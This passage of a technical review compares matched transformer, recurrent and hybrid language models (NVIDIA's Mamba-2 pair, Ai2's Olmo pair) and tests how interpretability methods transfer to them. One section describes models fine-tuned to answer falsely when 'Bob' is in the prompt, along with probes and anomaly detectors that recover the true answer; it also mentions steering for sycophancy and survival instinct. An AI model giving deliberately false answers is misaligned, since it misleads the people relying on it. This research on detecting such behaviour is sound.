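Mamba-2's errors at 500 tokens are unlikely to come from a lack of space in its state. Based on the dimensions in the paper, the state holds about 1 million numbers per layer, or 59 million in all, far more than a short phone book needs. What the model has learned to store, and how it retrieves it, probably matters more than the size of the state. Waleffe and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on the task would help, but they did not try it.

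### What four attention layers add

The hybrid does the phone-book task perfectly up to about 5,500 tokens, beyond the length it was trained on. Another version, trained further on long texts, can handle phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. Four attention layers are apparently enough to restore exact copying.

On twelve standard tasks, the hybrid averages 55.8, Mamba-2 54.7 and the transformer 53.2. Waleffe and colleagues emphasise that the hybrid beats the transformer on all twelve, but some of the margins are tiny, such as 39.7 against 39.5 on RACE, a reading test. Mamba-2, which has no attention, leads the transformer by 1.5 points on average, more than half of the hybrid's 2.6-point lead.

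Part of the hybrid's lead could also come from tuning. Waleffe and colleagues tried different proportions of attention and MLP layers in models with 130 million parameters, and found the lowest loss with about 8% attention. They checked this at 840 million parameters before training the large hybrid. The transformer follows a standard GPT-3 layout with some newer components, and they report no similar search for it.

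The long-text results are less consistent than the phone-book scores. Waleffe and colleagues trained long-context versions of both models on another 50 billion tokens and tested them in two ways.

| Context | RULER, 13 artificial tasks: transformer / hybrid | Nine tasks with real documents: transformer / hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 77.6 / 82.0 | 40.7 / 40.8 |
| 16K | 62.3 / 74.2 | 45.2 / 44.6 |
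| 32K | 56.5 / 69.9 | 45.6 / 44.2 |

Nearly half of the hybrid's 13-point lead on RULER at 32K comes from variable tracking, a task in which the model has to follow a value through a chain of assignments. The hybrid scores 79.9 and the transformer 0.4, because the transformer tends to copy the answer from the worked example in the prompt. This is a real failure, but not a failure to retrieve information over long distances. The models also handle position differently. The transformer's rotary position encoding needed an adjustment for longer texts, while the hybrid has no position encoding.

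With real documents, the transformer is slightly ahead, mainly on questions that require combining several passages. On HotpotQA, a test of this kind, the transformer scores 48.2 and the hybrid 41.9 when the irrelevant passages come from Wikipedia. The order reverses when they come from HotpotQA itself, as in RULER, with the hybrid scoring 38.5 and the transformer 35.0.

Prompt wording also affects them unequally. On Musique, another multi-passage test, small changes in wording made the 4K hybrid's score range from 10.6 to 16.2, while the transformer's ranged only from 15.3 to 17.7. Developers had optimised most of these prompts for transformers. A fair comparison should use several prompts for each model, because otherwise the result may mostly reflect which architecture the prompt was written for.

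### Which of NVIDIA's models are public

Waleffe and colleagues released their training code and the weights of Mamba-2 and the hybrid, but they do not list the transformer among the released models. NVIDIA publishes Mamba-2 on Hugging Face as *mamba2-8b-3t-4k* and the hybrid as *mamba2-hybrid-8b-3t-4k*, both under the Apache 2.0 licence. It also publishes *mamba2-hybrid-8b-3t-128k*, the version of the hybrid with the longest context.

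These weights are in the format of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software. Most interpretability tools are written for the format of Hugging Face's Transformers library. A third party, ib-ssm, offers a converted copy of the recurrent model as *mamba2-8b-3t-4k-hf*. A researcher should check that this copy reproduces some of the published scores before relying on it.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the main comparison without the transformer, but the two public models still form a useful pair because they share data, tokenizer, token budget and recipe. Comparing them can show what changes when a recurrent model gains four attention layers, although the hybrid also has MLPs and fewer recurrent layers.

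The training data are not public. Waleffe and colleagues describe them only as 70% English, 15% other languages and 15% code, drawn from predecessors of the dataset used to train NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, so nobody outside NVIDIA can train the missing transformer on the same text or check whether a test question appeared in it.

### How Ai2 built the Olmo pair

Ai2 had already trained Olmo 3, so it had to train only one new model. Three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, and the rest use full attention. To make the hybrid, Ai2 replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, kept the full-attention layers, and trimmed the model to about the same size and speed as Olmo 3.

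The pair thus compares local attention with recurrence in most of the network, while both models can still access any earlier token through full attention. It doesn't test a model without attention. An interpretability method that works on Olmo Hybrid may still fail on a purely recurrent model, since the method could be relying on the attention layers.

None of the suites from NVIDIA, Ai2 or Allen-Zhu includes public weights for both a transformer and a purely recurrent model at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Pythia-6.9B and RWKV-4 7B are both public, but they are less closely matched and were trained on only about 300 billion tokens of the Pile.

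### What the hybrid gained at each stage

During pretraining, Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl with 35% fewer tokens and Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer. That makes it 1.5 times as data-efficient on the loss and 2.0 times on MMLU. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* claims roughly twice the data efficiency on the main tests, which fits the MMLU result but is too high for the loss.

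Ai2 then trained both models in two more stages. Mid-training used a smaller, more selective dataset, and long-context training prepared them for longer texts. The table lists Olmo 3's score first, then Olmo Hybrid's. The last four rows are tests that Ai2 had not used while developing Olmo 3.

| Test | After pretraining | After mid-training | After long-context training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 23.3 / 27.0 | 59.8 / 61.2 | 54.6 / 55.1 |
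| Code | 19.6 / 17.1 | 32.1 / 32.9 | 30.9 / 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 / 67.4 | 67.3 / 70.9 | 66.2 / 70.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 / 75.5 | 78.2 / 81.3 | 78.2 / 80.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 / 66.8 | 71.3 / 73.6 | 72.5 / 72.9 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 48.6 / 52.2 | 65.9 / 68.6 | 64.0 / 65.2 |
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 31.2 / 35.7 | 36.6 / 43.1 | 37.2 / 41.7 |
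| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 / 2.9 | 17.8 / 17.7 | 17.7 / 16.8 |
| DM Math (mathematics) | 15.7 / 13.2 | 23.8 / 23.7 | 23.6 / 23.4 |

The hybrid's lead in multiple-choice questions is the most reliable result, at 2.2 to 3.8 points in both groups after every stage. In code, it starts 2.5 points behind and ends 1.5 ahead. LBPP, the separate programming test, never shows a lead for the hybrid. A claim that recurrence helps or hurts programming would therefore depend on the test and the stage. (For pretraining, some of the gains that Merrill and colleagues give in their text, such as 4.3 points in math, do not match these scores.)

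On RULER, the order of the models depends on length.

| Context | Olmo 3, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8K | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16K | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32K | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64K | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

Olmo 3 leads by 3 points at 4K, but the hybrid is ahead from 8K onwards. DroPE, which removes the rotary position encoding, lowers the hybrid's scores slightly up to 16K and raises them beyond that.

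Olmo 3's score at 64K differs between two sets of results in the same report. It is 70.9 in the first set and 67.8 in the second, where Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid with models from other developers. This 3.1-point difference gives a sense of how precise the scores are, and it is about half the 6.0-point gap between the architectures when both use YaRN.

### What was not equal between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

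Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 differ in more than architecture, because Ai2 had improved its methods since training Olmo 3 and used several of the improvements for the hybrid. The two are still more closely matched than most pairs of models from different developers, and Lambert, in Interconnects, describes the hybrid as "almost identical" to Olmo 3 apart from its architecture.

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B | Results it could affect |
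|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | original 7B mix | improved mix from Olmo 3 32B | all |
| Learning-rate schedule | piecewise | cosine curve, down to 10% of the peak | all, especially late in pretraining |
| Width and heads | 4,096 and 32 | 3,840 and 30 | all, and comparisons of internal vectors |
| Parameters | 6.8B | 7.0B | all |
| Tokens at the losses used in the scaling analysis | 5.9T | 5.5T | final loss |
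| Mid-training data | 7B mix | lightly filtered mix from Olmo 3 32B | mid-training and later |
| Mid-training batch | original size | doubled | mid-training and later |
| Mid-training runs | 7B recipe | two runs on different 100B-token subsets, merged | mid-training and later |
| Long-context method | YaRN | DroPE in the released model | long texts |

The most serious of these differences is the pretraining data. A new mix can raise scores in one subject and lower them in another, and the hybrid's pretraining scores fit that pattern, since they are higher on exam questions but lower on code. The new mix could also change the loss on Common Crawl if it altered the share of similar web text.

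In preliminary experiments, Ai2 trained the hybrid on Olmo 3's original 7B mix and saw similar trends on the pretraining tests, which makes it unlikely that the new data explain the whole advantage. But these experiments covered only the beginning of training, and Merrill and colleagues give no figures for them, so the data could still account for part of the final gap.

Ai2's small hybrids and transformers shared both training data and recipe. The hybrid had the lower average loss on math, code and question-answering text at all seven sizes, but its advantage shrank from 0.078 bits per byte at 60 million parameters (1.077 against 1.155) to 0.013 at 1 billion (0.669 against 0.682). The hybrid also had more parameters at every size, which could explain some of the difference. These results provide independent support for a real benefit from the architecture, but they do not show how large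 it should be at 7 billion parameters.

Merrill and colleagues report that the learning-rate schedules matched closely for most of the run and diverged later. That late difference is unlikely to explain an advantage that appeared early. It may even have led Ai2 to underestimate the token savings, because Ai2 measured the hybrid partway through its run, when a high learning rate was probably still lowering its scores.

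The differences in size and token count are too small to matter much, and their effects are in opposite directions. With the exponents Merrill and colleagues fitted, 3% more parameters would cut the part of the loss due to limited model size by less than 1%. Training on 7% fewer tokens would raise the part due to limited data by less than 2%.

The changes to mid-training matter more for anyone who uses the later checkpoints. Merging combines the weights of two runs into one model, which often improves performance, and the hybrid's two runs also covered more text than one run would have. The hybrid went from 2.5 points behind in code to 0.8 ahead during mid-training. Better mid-training could have caused that change, so the scores from the end of pretraining are better evidence about architecture.

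Replacing a sliding-window layer with a Gated DeltaNet layer also introduces an output gate and the short convolutions discussed earlier, along with the recurrent update, so the Olmo pair measures the combined effect of these changes.

### What changed between the two versions of the report

Ai2 published its report in March 2026 and revised it in April. The revision left the scores after each stage, the RULER results for the Olmo pair and the list of mismatches unchanged. It changed the explanation of the result and the discussion of how the work relates to earlier studies.

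In March, Merrill and colleagues wrote that "a controlled comparison between transformer and hybrid LMs at large scale is lacking". In April, they revised the paper to include NVIDIA's hybrid among earlier work and limited the claim to "modern hybrid LMs". The first version had overlooked NVIDIA's study, which matched training more closely but used older recurrent layers and fewer training tokens.

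The April version is also more careful about the cause. The March introduction attributes the hybrid's token savings to its expressivity, meaning the range of problems an architecture can represent. The corresponding sentence in April says only that hybrids use tokens more efficiently. The new abstract says it is unclear why solving certain formal problems should help with unrelated tasks, and offers a theoretical argument as a possible answer. Either version can be cited for the size of the gain, but the later one is the better source for the explanation.

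### Models that look like pairs

Merrill and colleagues also tested many of the other models of similar size that might be used in place of the Olmo pair, and their results show why these models are not properly matched.

*RecurrentGemma and Gemma.* Google trained the 9-billion-parameter RecurrentGemma on 2 trillion tokens. A matched Gemma transformer would need the same size, training data and token count. RecurrentGemma is also a hybrid that combines recurrent updates with attention to about the last 2,000 tokens, so it is a poor stand-in for a purely recurrent model.

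Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model, is close to the Olmo pair in size, training tokens and compute, but it is not a match because of its different training data and the odd programming scores discussed earlier.

*xLSTM.* The 7-billion-parameter xLSTM is also purely recurrent, but it trained on about 2 trillion tokens, a third as many as Olmo. Its scores are surprisingly low even for that amount of text. On the science questions in ARC, it scores 46.7, while RecurrentGemma, trained on a similar number of tokens, scores 82.6. On LAMBADA it scores 19.7, while every other model in the comparison scores at least 68.8. Mamba-130M, about a fiftieth of its size, scored 44.3 on a version of the same test. Merrill and colleagues ran xLSTM on an older software version and in a different number format from the rest, so a technical problem is plausible. These scores need to be reproduced before they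 can support any conclusions about recurrence.

Three quarters of Kimi Linear's layers use a relative of Gated DeltaNet and the rest use attention, as in Olmo Hybrid. It trained on about 6 trillion tokens. But Kimi Linear is a mixture of experts with 48 billion parameters, and it uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. A matched transformer would need the same experts and the same rule for choosing among them. Olmo 3 has neither, and the comparison in the Olmo Hybrid report includes no such transformer. Kimi's developers could use an internal baseline to answer their own questions about architecture, but outside researchers can study that baseline's activity only if they have its weights.

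Hybrids with public weights also exist at much larger sizes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-H* presents base models with up to 56 billion parameters. NVIDIA made the 47-billion-parameter version by compressing the largest model, so it is not an independent comparison. A matched study of the 56-billion-parameter hybrid would need a transformer trained on the same data at about the same scale.

### Why larger pairs are hard to make

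Training cost is the clearest obstacle. In Ai2's tests, Olmo Hybrid processed about 8,200 tokens per second on each H100 GPU. At that speed, training on 6 trillion tokens takes around 200,000 GPU-hours, or about $500,000 at the $2.50 per hour implied by Allen-Zhu's figures. NVIDIA's seven runs would cost about $1.6 million at the same hourly rate and similar efficiency, and the slow Mamba run would add to that. These estimates exclude failed runs, tuning and staff.

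This also explains why the Olmo pair has so many small mismatches. Reusing Olmo 3 as the baseline saved Ai2 the expense of training a second transformer. Ai2 also wanted a good model as well as a controlled experiment, and these aims conflict. A strict match would have required either training the hybrid with an outdated recipe, which would have made it a weaker release, or retraining Olmo 3 with the new one.

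Merrill and colleagues estimate that training Olmo Hybrid took 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen 3 8B, a transformer of similar size, used about seven times as much. xAI's Grok 4, among the largest training runs as of September 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to an estimate from that month, or 1,900 times as much as Olmo Hybrid. Developers have probably used even more compute since. At the costs above, a matched copy of such a model with another architecture would cost around $1 billion.

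Results from 7-billion-parameter pairs may not hold across such a gap. In NVIDIA's study, the purely recurrent models' MMLU deficit shrank from 17 points in the shorter training run to 1.4 in the longer one. A researcher with only the shorter run would have concluded that recurrent models cannot answer multiple-choice questions. The difficulty with phone books persisted in the longer run, but we can't tell from these models whether it would remain with a thousand times more compute.

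Even a group with enough money and computing power needs the original training text to build a matched model, and most developers of large models do not publish theirs. NVIDIA later released most of the pretraining data for its hybrid Nemotron Nano 2, which lets outsiders train a transformer on a similar corpus. An exact match would require all of the data, along with the proportions and order in which the model received it.

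Developers also have little reason to release a baseline. A company that compares two architectures usually wants to choose one for its next product, and it has no customers for the other. Outside researchers need both models to study the comparison. NVIDIA could make its 2024 study much more useful, at almost no cost, by publishing the 8-billion-parameter transformer it has already trained.

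## Testing interpretability methods on matched models

The main matched comparisons of interpretability methods so far use models of up to about 3 billion parameters, trained on the Pile or SlimPajama.

How easily a method transfers to another architecture depends largely on which part of the network it uses. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Methods that read or modify the residual stream can run on all three architectures with few changes, but methods that rely on attention weights need a substitute in Mamba and RWKV, which have none.

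### Steering with activation differences

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, the published version of their 2024 preprint, tested three methods on recurrent models. The first was contrastive activation addition, a way of computing a steering vector. It starts from questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter, and compares the residual stream at that letter:

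steering vector = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | no behaviour)

Here h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer. The researcher multiplies the steering vector by a multiplier, usually between −3 and 3, and adds the result to the residual stream while the model answers new questions. A positive multiplier should make the behaviour more likely, and a negative one less likely.

Mamba-2.8B and the transformer BTLM-3B, the pair with shared training data, both responded moderately to steering. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was 0.15 for Mamba (on survival instinct) and 0.20 for BTLM (on hallucination). Mamba responded somewhat less than BTLM on many of the seven behaviours, and steering hardly affected sycophancy in either model.

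In the pair matched only by size, RWKV-5 7B responded less than Llama 2 7B Chat on some behaviours, but its response was steadier. Llama 2's response sometimes reversed as the multiplier grew.

For each multiplier, Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect. Mamba has about twice as many layers as a transformer of its size, so this choice should have favoured Mamba and can't explain its weaker response. The strength of the intervention might explain it. Paulo and colleagues did not rescale the vectors to a common length, because activations differ in size between the models and vectors of equal length have unequal effects. A multiplier of 1 therefore shifts each model's activations by that model's own average difference between the two kinds of answer. This is a sensible unit, but a model that separates the answers less at that layer is also steered less strongly. The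 results show that steering works on Mamba, but a gap of 0.05 between the largest effects on two different behaviours is weak evidence about the role of recurrence.

### Steering the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues also applied this subtraction to the recurrent state. In Mamba, that means both the state itself and the recent inputs that the short convolution keeps. They had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers.

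Changing the state altered behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV-5. Changing the state and the residual stream together usually worked slightly better than changing the residual stream alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. One likely reason is that changing the residual stream already alters the state in later layers.

In ordinary steering, the researcher adds a vector at every token the model generates, but state steering needs only one intervention. Paulo and colleagues changed RWKV-5's state once, just before its response, using the difference between an instruction to use French and one to write in English. The model then told a story in French about dogs.

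A change to the state persists because each update carries part of the old state forward. In the simple recurrence from Mamba-2, a change of Δ becomes αΔ after one token, where α is that token's decay factor. After many tokens, it is Δ multiplied by all of their decay factors. With a constant decay factor of 0.99, about 37% of the direct change would remain after 100 tokens, compared with almost none at 0.9.

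There was no equivalent experiment on a transformer, which a researcher could run by changing the stored keys and values. The result therefore gives users of recurrent models another tool but does not show that these models are easier to steer than transformers.

### Reading predictions from the middle layers

The logit lens, which decodes a middle layer with the output matrix, can fail simply because the middle layers represent information differently from the last one. The tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer:

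TunedLensₗ(h) = LogitLens(Aₗh + bₗ)

The matrix Aₗ and vector bₗ are trained so that the decoded prediction is close to the model's final prediction. The rest of the model stays fixed.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Mamba and RWKV-4 on part of the Pile's validation set and compared them with lenses for Pythia. These models are more closely matched than the 7-billion-parameter pair used for steering. In every family, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

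In the preprint's appendix, Mamba's tuned lens had a higher perplexity at every model size than the other models' tuned lenses at the same fraction of depth, even though Mamba's final predictions are better than Pythia's. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the cause is the matrix Mamba shares between input and output. The shared matrix explains the logit lens results well, but a tuned lens can learn to correct for part of its effect. Training a tuned lens on a transformer with a shared matrix would test the explanation directly.

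### Finding what a model knows when it answers falsely

The third method is meant to recover the correct answer from a model's activations when its output is wrong. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B separately on each of eleven tasks. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob".

Paulo and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that take the residual stream as input, on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A successful probe must recover the correct answer when the model gives a false one, after training only on examples where the model's answers were correct.

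The score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table also includes a second test, in which a detector uses probe outputs from all layers to tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions. It measures how far each question's outputs are from the typical pattern for easy Alice questions.

| Probe | Correct answer: Mamba | Correct answer: BTLM | Anomaly: Mamba | Anomaly: BTLM |
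|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of answers | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Contrastive clustering (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Two entries differ from the main table in both versions of the paper. That table gives BTLM 0.52 for logistic regression on pairs and Mamba 0.82 for the anomaly detector based on linear discriminant analysis, but the task scores in the preprint's appendix average 0.71 and 0.79. BTLM scored 0.52 on the last task alone, so that entry is probably a copying error. Anyone who relies on the main table would think logistic regression on pairs works on Mamba and fails on the transformer.

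With the corrected values, each probe does slightly better on Mamba, by 0.01 to 0.07. About half of the average advantage comes from SciQ, a set of science questions. On two of the arithmetic tasks, the probes do no better than guessing on either model.

The anomaly detector does slightly better on BTLM on average, but results vary widely by task. With logistic regression, it scores 1.00 for BTLM and 0.60 for Mamba on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. On a task about capitals, it scores 0.55 for BTLM and 0.65 for Mamba. Mamba's lower average could be partly due to its extra layers, which give the detector more inputs, so it needs more examples to estimate a typical pattern. With only one fine-tuned model per task, these results support the claim that both methods transfer to Mamba, but they are not enough to rank the architectures.

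### Matching features with sparse autoencoders

Steering and probing can work equally well on two models that represent information in quite different ways. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares the representations themselves in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose training recipes differ.

Individual neurons are hard to compare because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and Mamba has no direct counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons. Wang and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

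fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ close to x, and a penalty on the total activity keeps most features inactive. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as the phrase "more or less".

Wang and colleagues trained one autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They ran both models on the same million tokens and recorded each feature's activity. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it. The similarity score is the average of these correlations.

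The best match among 589,824 candidates will look fairly good even by chance, and two autoencoders trained on the same model do not find identical features. Wang and colleagues measured both effects.

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia features with random features | below 0.20 |
| Pythia neurons with Mamba activations | 0.291 |
| Pythia features with Mamba features | 0.681 |
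| Pythia features with those of a Pythia trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

Retraining only the autoencoder, from another seed, lowers the score to 0.806. Retraining Pythia lowers it by another 0.081, and switching from Pythia to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044. This last step changes the training recipe as well as the architecture. For more than 60% of Pythia features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia.

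The gap stayed small when Wang and colleagues changed the autoencoders, the test text and the size of the models. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.055 and was largest at 2.8 billion parameters. The first version of the paper, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), gives higher scores, 0.74 for Mamba and 0.76 for the second Pythia, because it used text from OpenWebText instead of SlimPajama.

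The score also depends on the direction of the search. When Wang and colleagues started from Mamba's features and looked for matches in Pythia, the average rose to 0.74, above the score between the two Pythias. They attribute this to simple features, which are easier to match and appear in a larger share of Mamba's layers. The search from Pythia to Mamba also has twice as many candidates as the search between two Pythias, which probably raises its score a little. The search from Mamba would be better compared with a search between two Mambas trained with different seeds. The original family has only one Mamba at this size. Parc has six, but with much shorter training.

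RWKV fits the pattern less well. In an appendix, matching Pythia's features to those of RWKV-169M gives an average score of 0.61, while matching RWKV's features to Pythia's gives only 0.49. Wang and colleagues count this as further support for their conclusion, but 0.49 is far below any of the scores between Pythia and Mamba. Without a second RWKV model, we can't tell whether RWKV learns different features or the autoencoders work less well on it. Recurrence alone is unlikely to explain the low score, since Mamba is also recurrent.

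High scores also do not mean that the models share their more abstract features, because the best-matched features mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Features that GPT-4o rated as more complex had lower correlations, both across architectures and across seeds, though its ratings explained only 29% of the variation in human experts' complexity scores. Two features about the same theme can correlate weakly if they respond most strongly to different examples, so a low score does not prove that a feature is missing from the other model. Wang and colleagues found no feature that they could confidently call specific to one architecture.

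Shared training text may account for some of the similarity. Comparing Pythia with a transformer trained on another corpus would help test this. If that transformer's features matched Pythia's less well than Mamba's do, the data would affect the features more than the architecture does.

### How Mamba completes a repeated pattern

If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a language model will often predict B. In transformers, this prediction comes mostly from two attention heads. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of B also records that A came before. The second, called the induction head, attends to the position after the earlier A and copies the token from it. Researchers call a group of components that work together in this way a circuit.

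Wang and colleagues traced the corresponding circuit in Mamba-130M with path patching. They ran the model on a pattern such as "A B … A" and on a copy with a different token in place of B. They then copied one internal value from the second run into the first and let it affect the output only along selected routes. If the score for B drops, the value that was replaced carried information the model uses to predict B.

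Replacing the state in layer 17 just before the second A lowered the score for B by 8 to 10 points, whether the two As were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing it in layer 20 had a weaker effect, and in most other layers almost none. Replacing the input to the state at B changed nothing, but replacing it at the next token lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. Mamba's short convolution, which covers four tokens, combines A and B at that next position and writes them into the state together.

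Both architectures therefore join neighbouring tokens first and look up the stored pair later. Wang and colleagues call Mamba's delay "off by one" and found it again in a task of identifying who receives an object, but they don't know why it occurs. Because the convolution joins the tokens, the delay may have more to do with convolution than with recurrence. Allen-Zhu's public transformers with Canon layers, which also mix neighbouring tokens, could help separate the effects of the two.

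Wang and colleagues took the transformer circuit from earlier research and compared it with the Mamba circuit only qualitatively. They also traced the Mamba circuit in only one trained model, so a model trained with another seed might use different layers.

### Locating and editing facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) used a larger pair from the same families, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, to study where each model retrieves a fact such as the sport Michael Jordan played.

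Their first method was activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a prompt about Jordan, then on the same prompt about Pelé, and copies one internal vector from the first run into the second. The effect of that vector is

effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

where each p is the probability of "basketball" in one of the runs. An effect of 1 means that the copied vector fully restores the answer, and 0 means that it does nothing.

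Across 400 facts, Mamba's recall depended on the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers and on the last token of the prompt in the late layers, as earlier work had found in transformers. Up to about layer 46, restoring the residual stream had a strong effect only at the subject. After that, restoring it at the last token of the prompt recovered the answer almost completely.

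The roles of individual components matched less well. In Pythia, the MLP outputs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. No part of a Mamba block matters only at the subject. The output of its recurrent module matters mainly at the end, as attention does in Pythia, while the matrix that produces the block's final output matters at both positions.

Sen Sharma and colleagues then edited facts with a method called ROME. It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value when given a key. To replace a fact, ROME takes the vector k that reaches the matrix at the end of the subject's name, finds an output v that would make the model give the new answer, and adds a small correction Δ:

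(W + Δ)k ≈ v

Δ has rank one, so it is the product of one column and one row. A good edit changes the model's answer, still works when the question is reworded, and doesn't change related facts.

In transformers, ROME edits the output matrix of an MLP. Since Mamba has no separate MLPs, Sen Sharma and colleagues tested ROME on each of the three large matrices in Mamba's blocks, using 2,000 facts. Edits to each matrix succeeded over a range of early and middle layers. The block's output matrix gave the best results overall, while edits to the gate matrix failed unpredictably in some middle layers. A researcher relying only on activation patching might have chosen to edit the gate matrix, because the gate's effect, though weak, is concentrated at the subject, like that of a transformer's MLP.

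A third test checked whether a single linear map, estimated from five examples, can turn the model's representation of a subject into the answer for a given relation, such as a country's capital. These maps reproduced more than half of the model's answers for 10 of the 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

The differences in training recipe weaken these findings less than they would weaken a claim that the models differ, because such differences usually make models less alike. Similar results despite the mismatch are therefore fairly good evidence that a method transfers. Small contrasts, such as 10 relations against 11, are weak evidence because the comparison includes only one model of each kind. Sen Sharma and colleagues published in April 2024, two months before Transformer++ became available. Repeating their tests on Transformer++ and Mamba-2 would remove most of the recipe differences.

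### What recurrent layers do in hybrids

Research on newer recurrent layers has focused on hybrid models, mostly without comparing them to matched transformers. Without that comparison, a study can show how the parts of one model work together, but not how replacing attention changed the model.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studied Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. Each prompt contained eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and a question about one of them. Attention layers can look up the answer directly, so one might expect the recurrent layers to matter little.

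In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, Zeng and colleagues disabled one group of three recurrent layers just before the attention layer that finds the answer. That layer's attention to the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers made up for the loss. The researchers then copied these recurrent layers' output at the final token from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another. The model answered the question from the first prompt in 99% of cases, which showed that the recurrent layers had determined what attention searched for.

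Copying these layers' output showed that they matter, although switching them off would have suggested otherwise. Copying also worked between model families. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers in Granite with those from Qwen3.5, accuracy recovered to between 92% and 94% without any change to either model's weights. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 therefore appear able to perform the same function in a hybrid model.

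Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, tested twelve models, including transformers, on questions that need two steps. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must first find Alice and then her location. They copied the residual stream at the final token from one story into a second story where Alice is somewhere else. If the model then gives Alice's location in the second story, the copied vector contained her name, but if it gives her location in the first story, the vector already contained the answer.

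Kale and colleagues repeated this at every layer to see where the name turned into an answer. In Nemotron-H, attention layers did 95% of this conversion on one task, although they make up only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens. In hybrids that alternate the two kinds of layer, the conversion took about two attention layers, compared with roughly three to eight in models with attention in every layer. Kale and colleagues point out that these models were trained differently, so the contrast may not come from architecture alone.

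The recurrent layers can sometimes retrieve information too. In four of seven hybrids, writing a different fact into the recurrent state after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids showed this effect. A researcher who examines only a hybrid's attention layers could therefore miss part of the retrieval.

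The Olmo pair would suit a matched version of these experiments. Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 both use full attention in a quarter of their layers, so a researcher could test whether the sliding-window layers in Olmo 3 prepare the search the same way the recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid do.

### Porting a method to a recurrent model

A researcher first has to decide which parts of the two models to compare. The table lists the closest counterparts, based mainly on the studies above and the models' designs.

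| Transformer | Mamba | RWKV |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after a layer | Residual stream at the same fraction of depth, usually after twice as many blocks | Residual stream at the same fraction of depth |
| Attention output | Output of the convolution and recurrence, before the gate | Output of time mixing |
| MLP output | No separate counterpart | Output of channel mixing |
| MLP output matrix, for editing facts | Output matrix of the block | Probably the output matrix of channel mixing |
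| Stored keys and values | Recurrent state and recent convolution inputs | Recurrent state and the previous token's vector |
| Attention weight | Weight calculated from the recurrence | Weight calculated from the key and the decay |

Wang and colleagues found that features from one Pythia layer usually match Mamba features at about twice the layer number. Sen Sharma and colleagues often changed ten neighbouring Mamba layers at once, which corresponds to about five transformer layers. Changing ten layers in both models would therefore affect a much larger share of the transformer.

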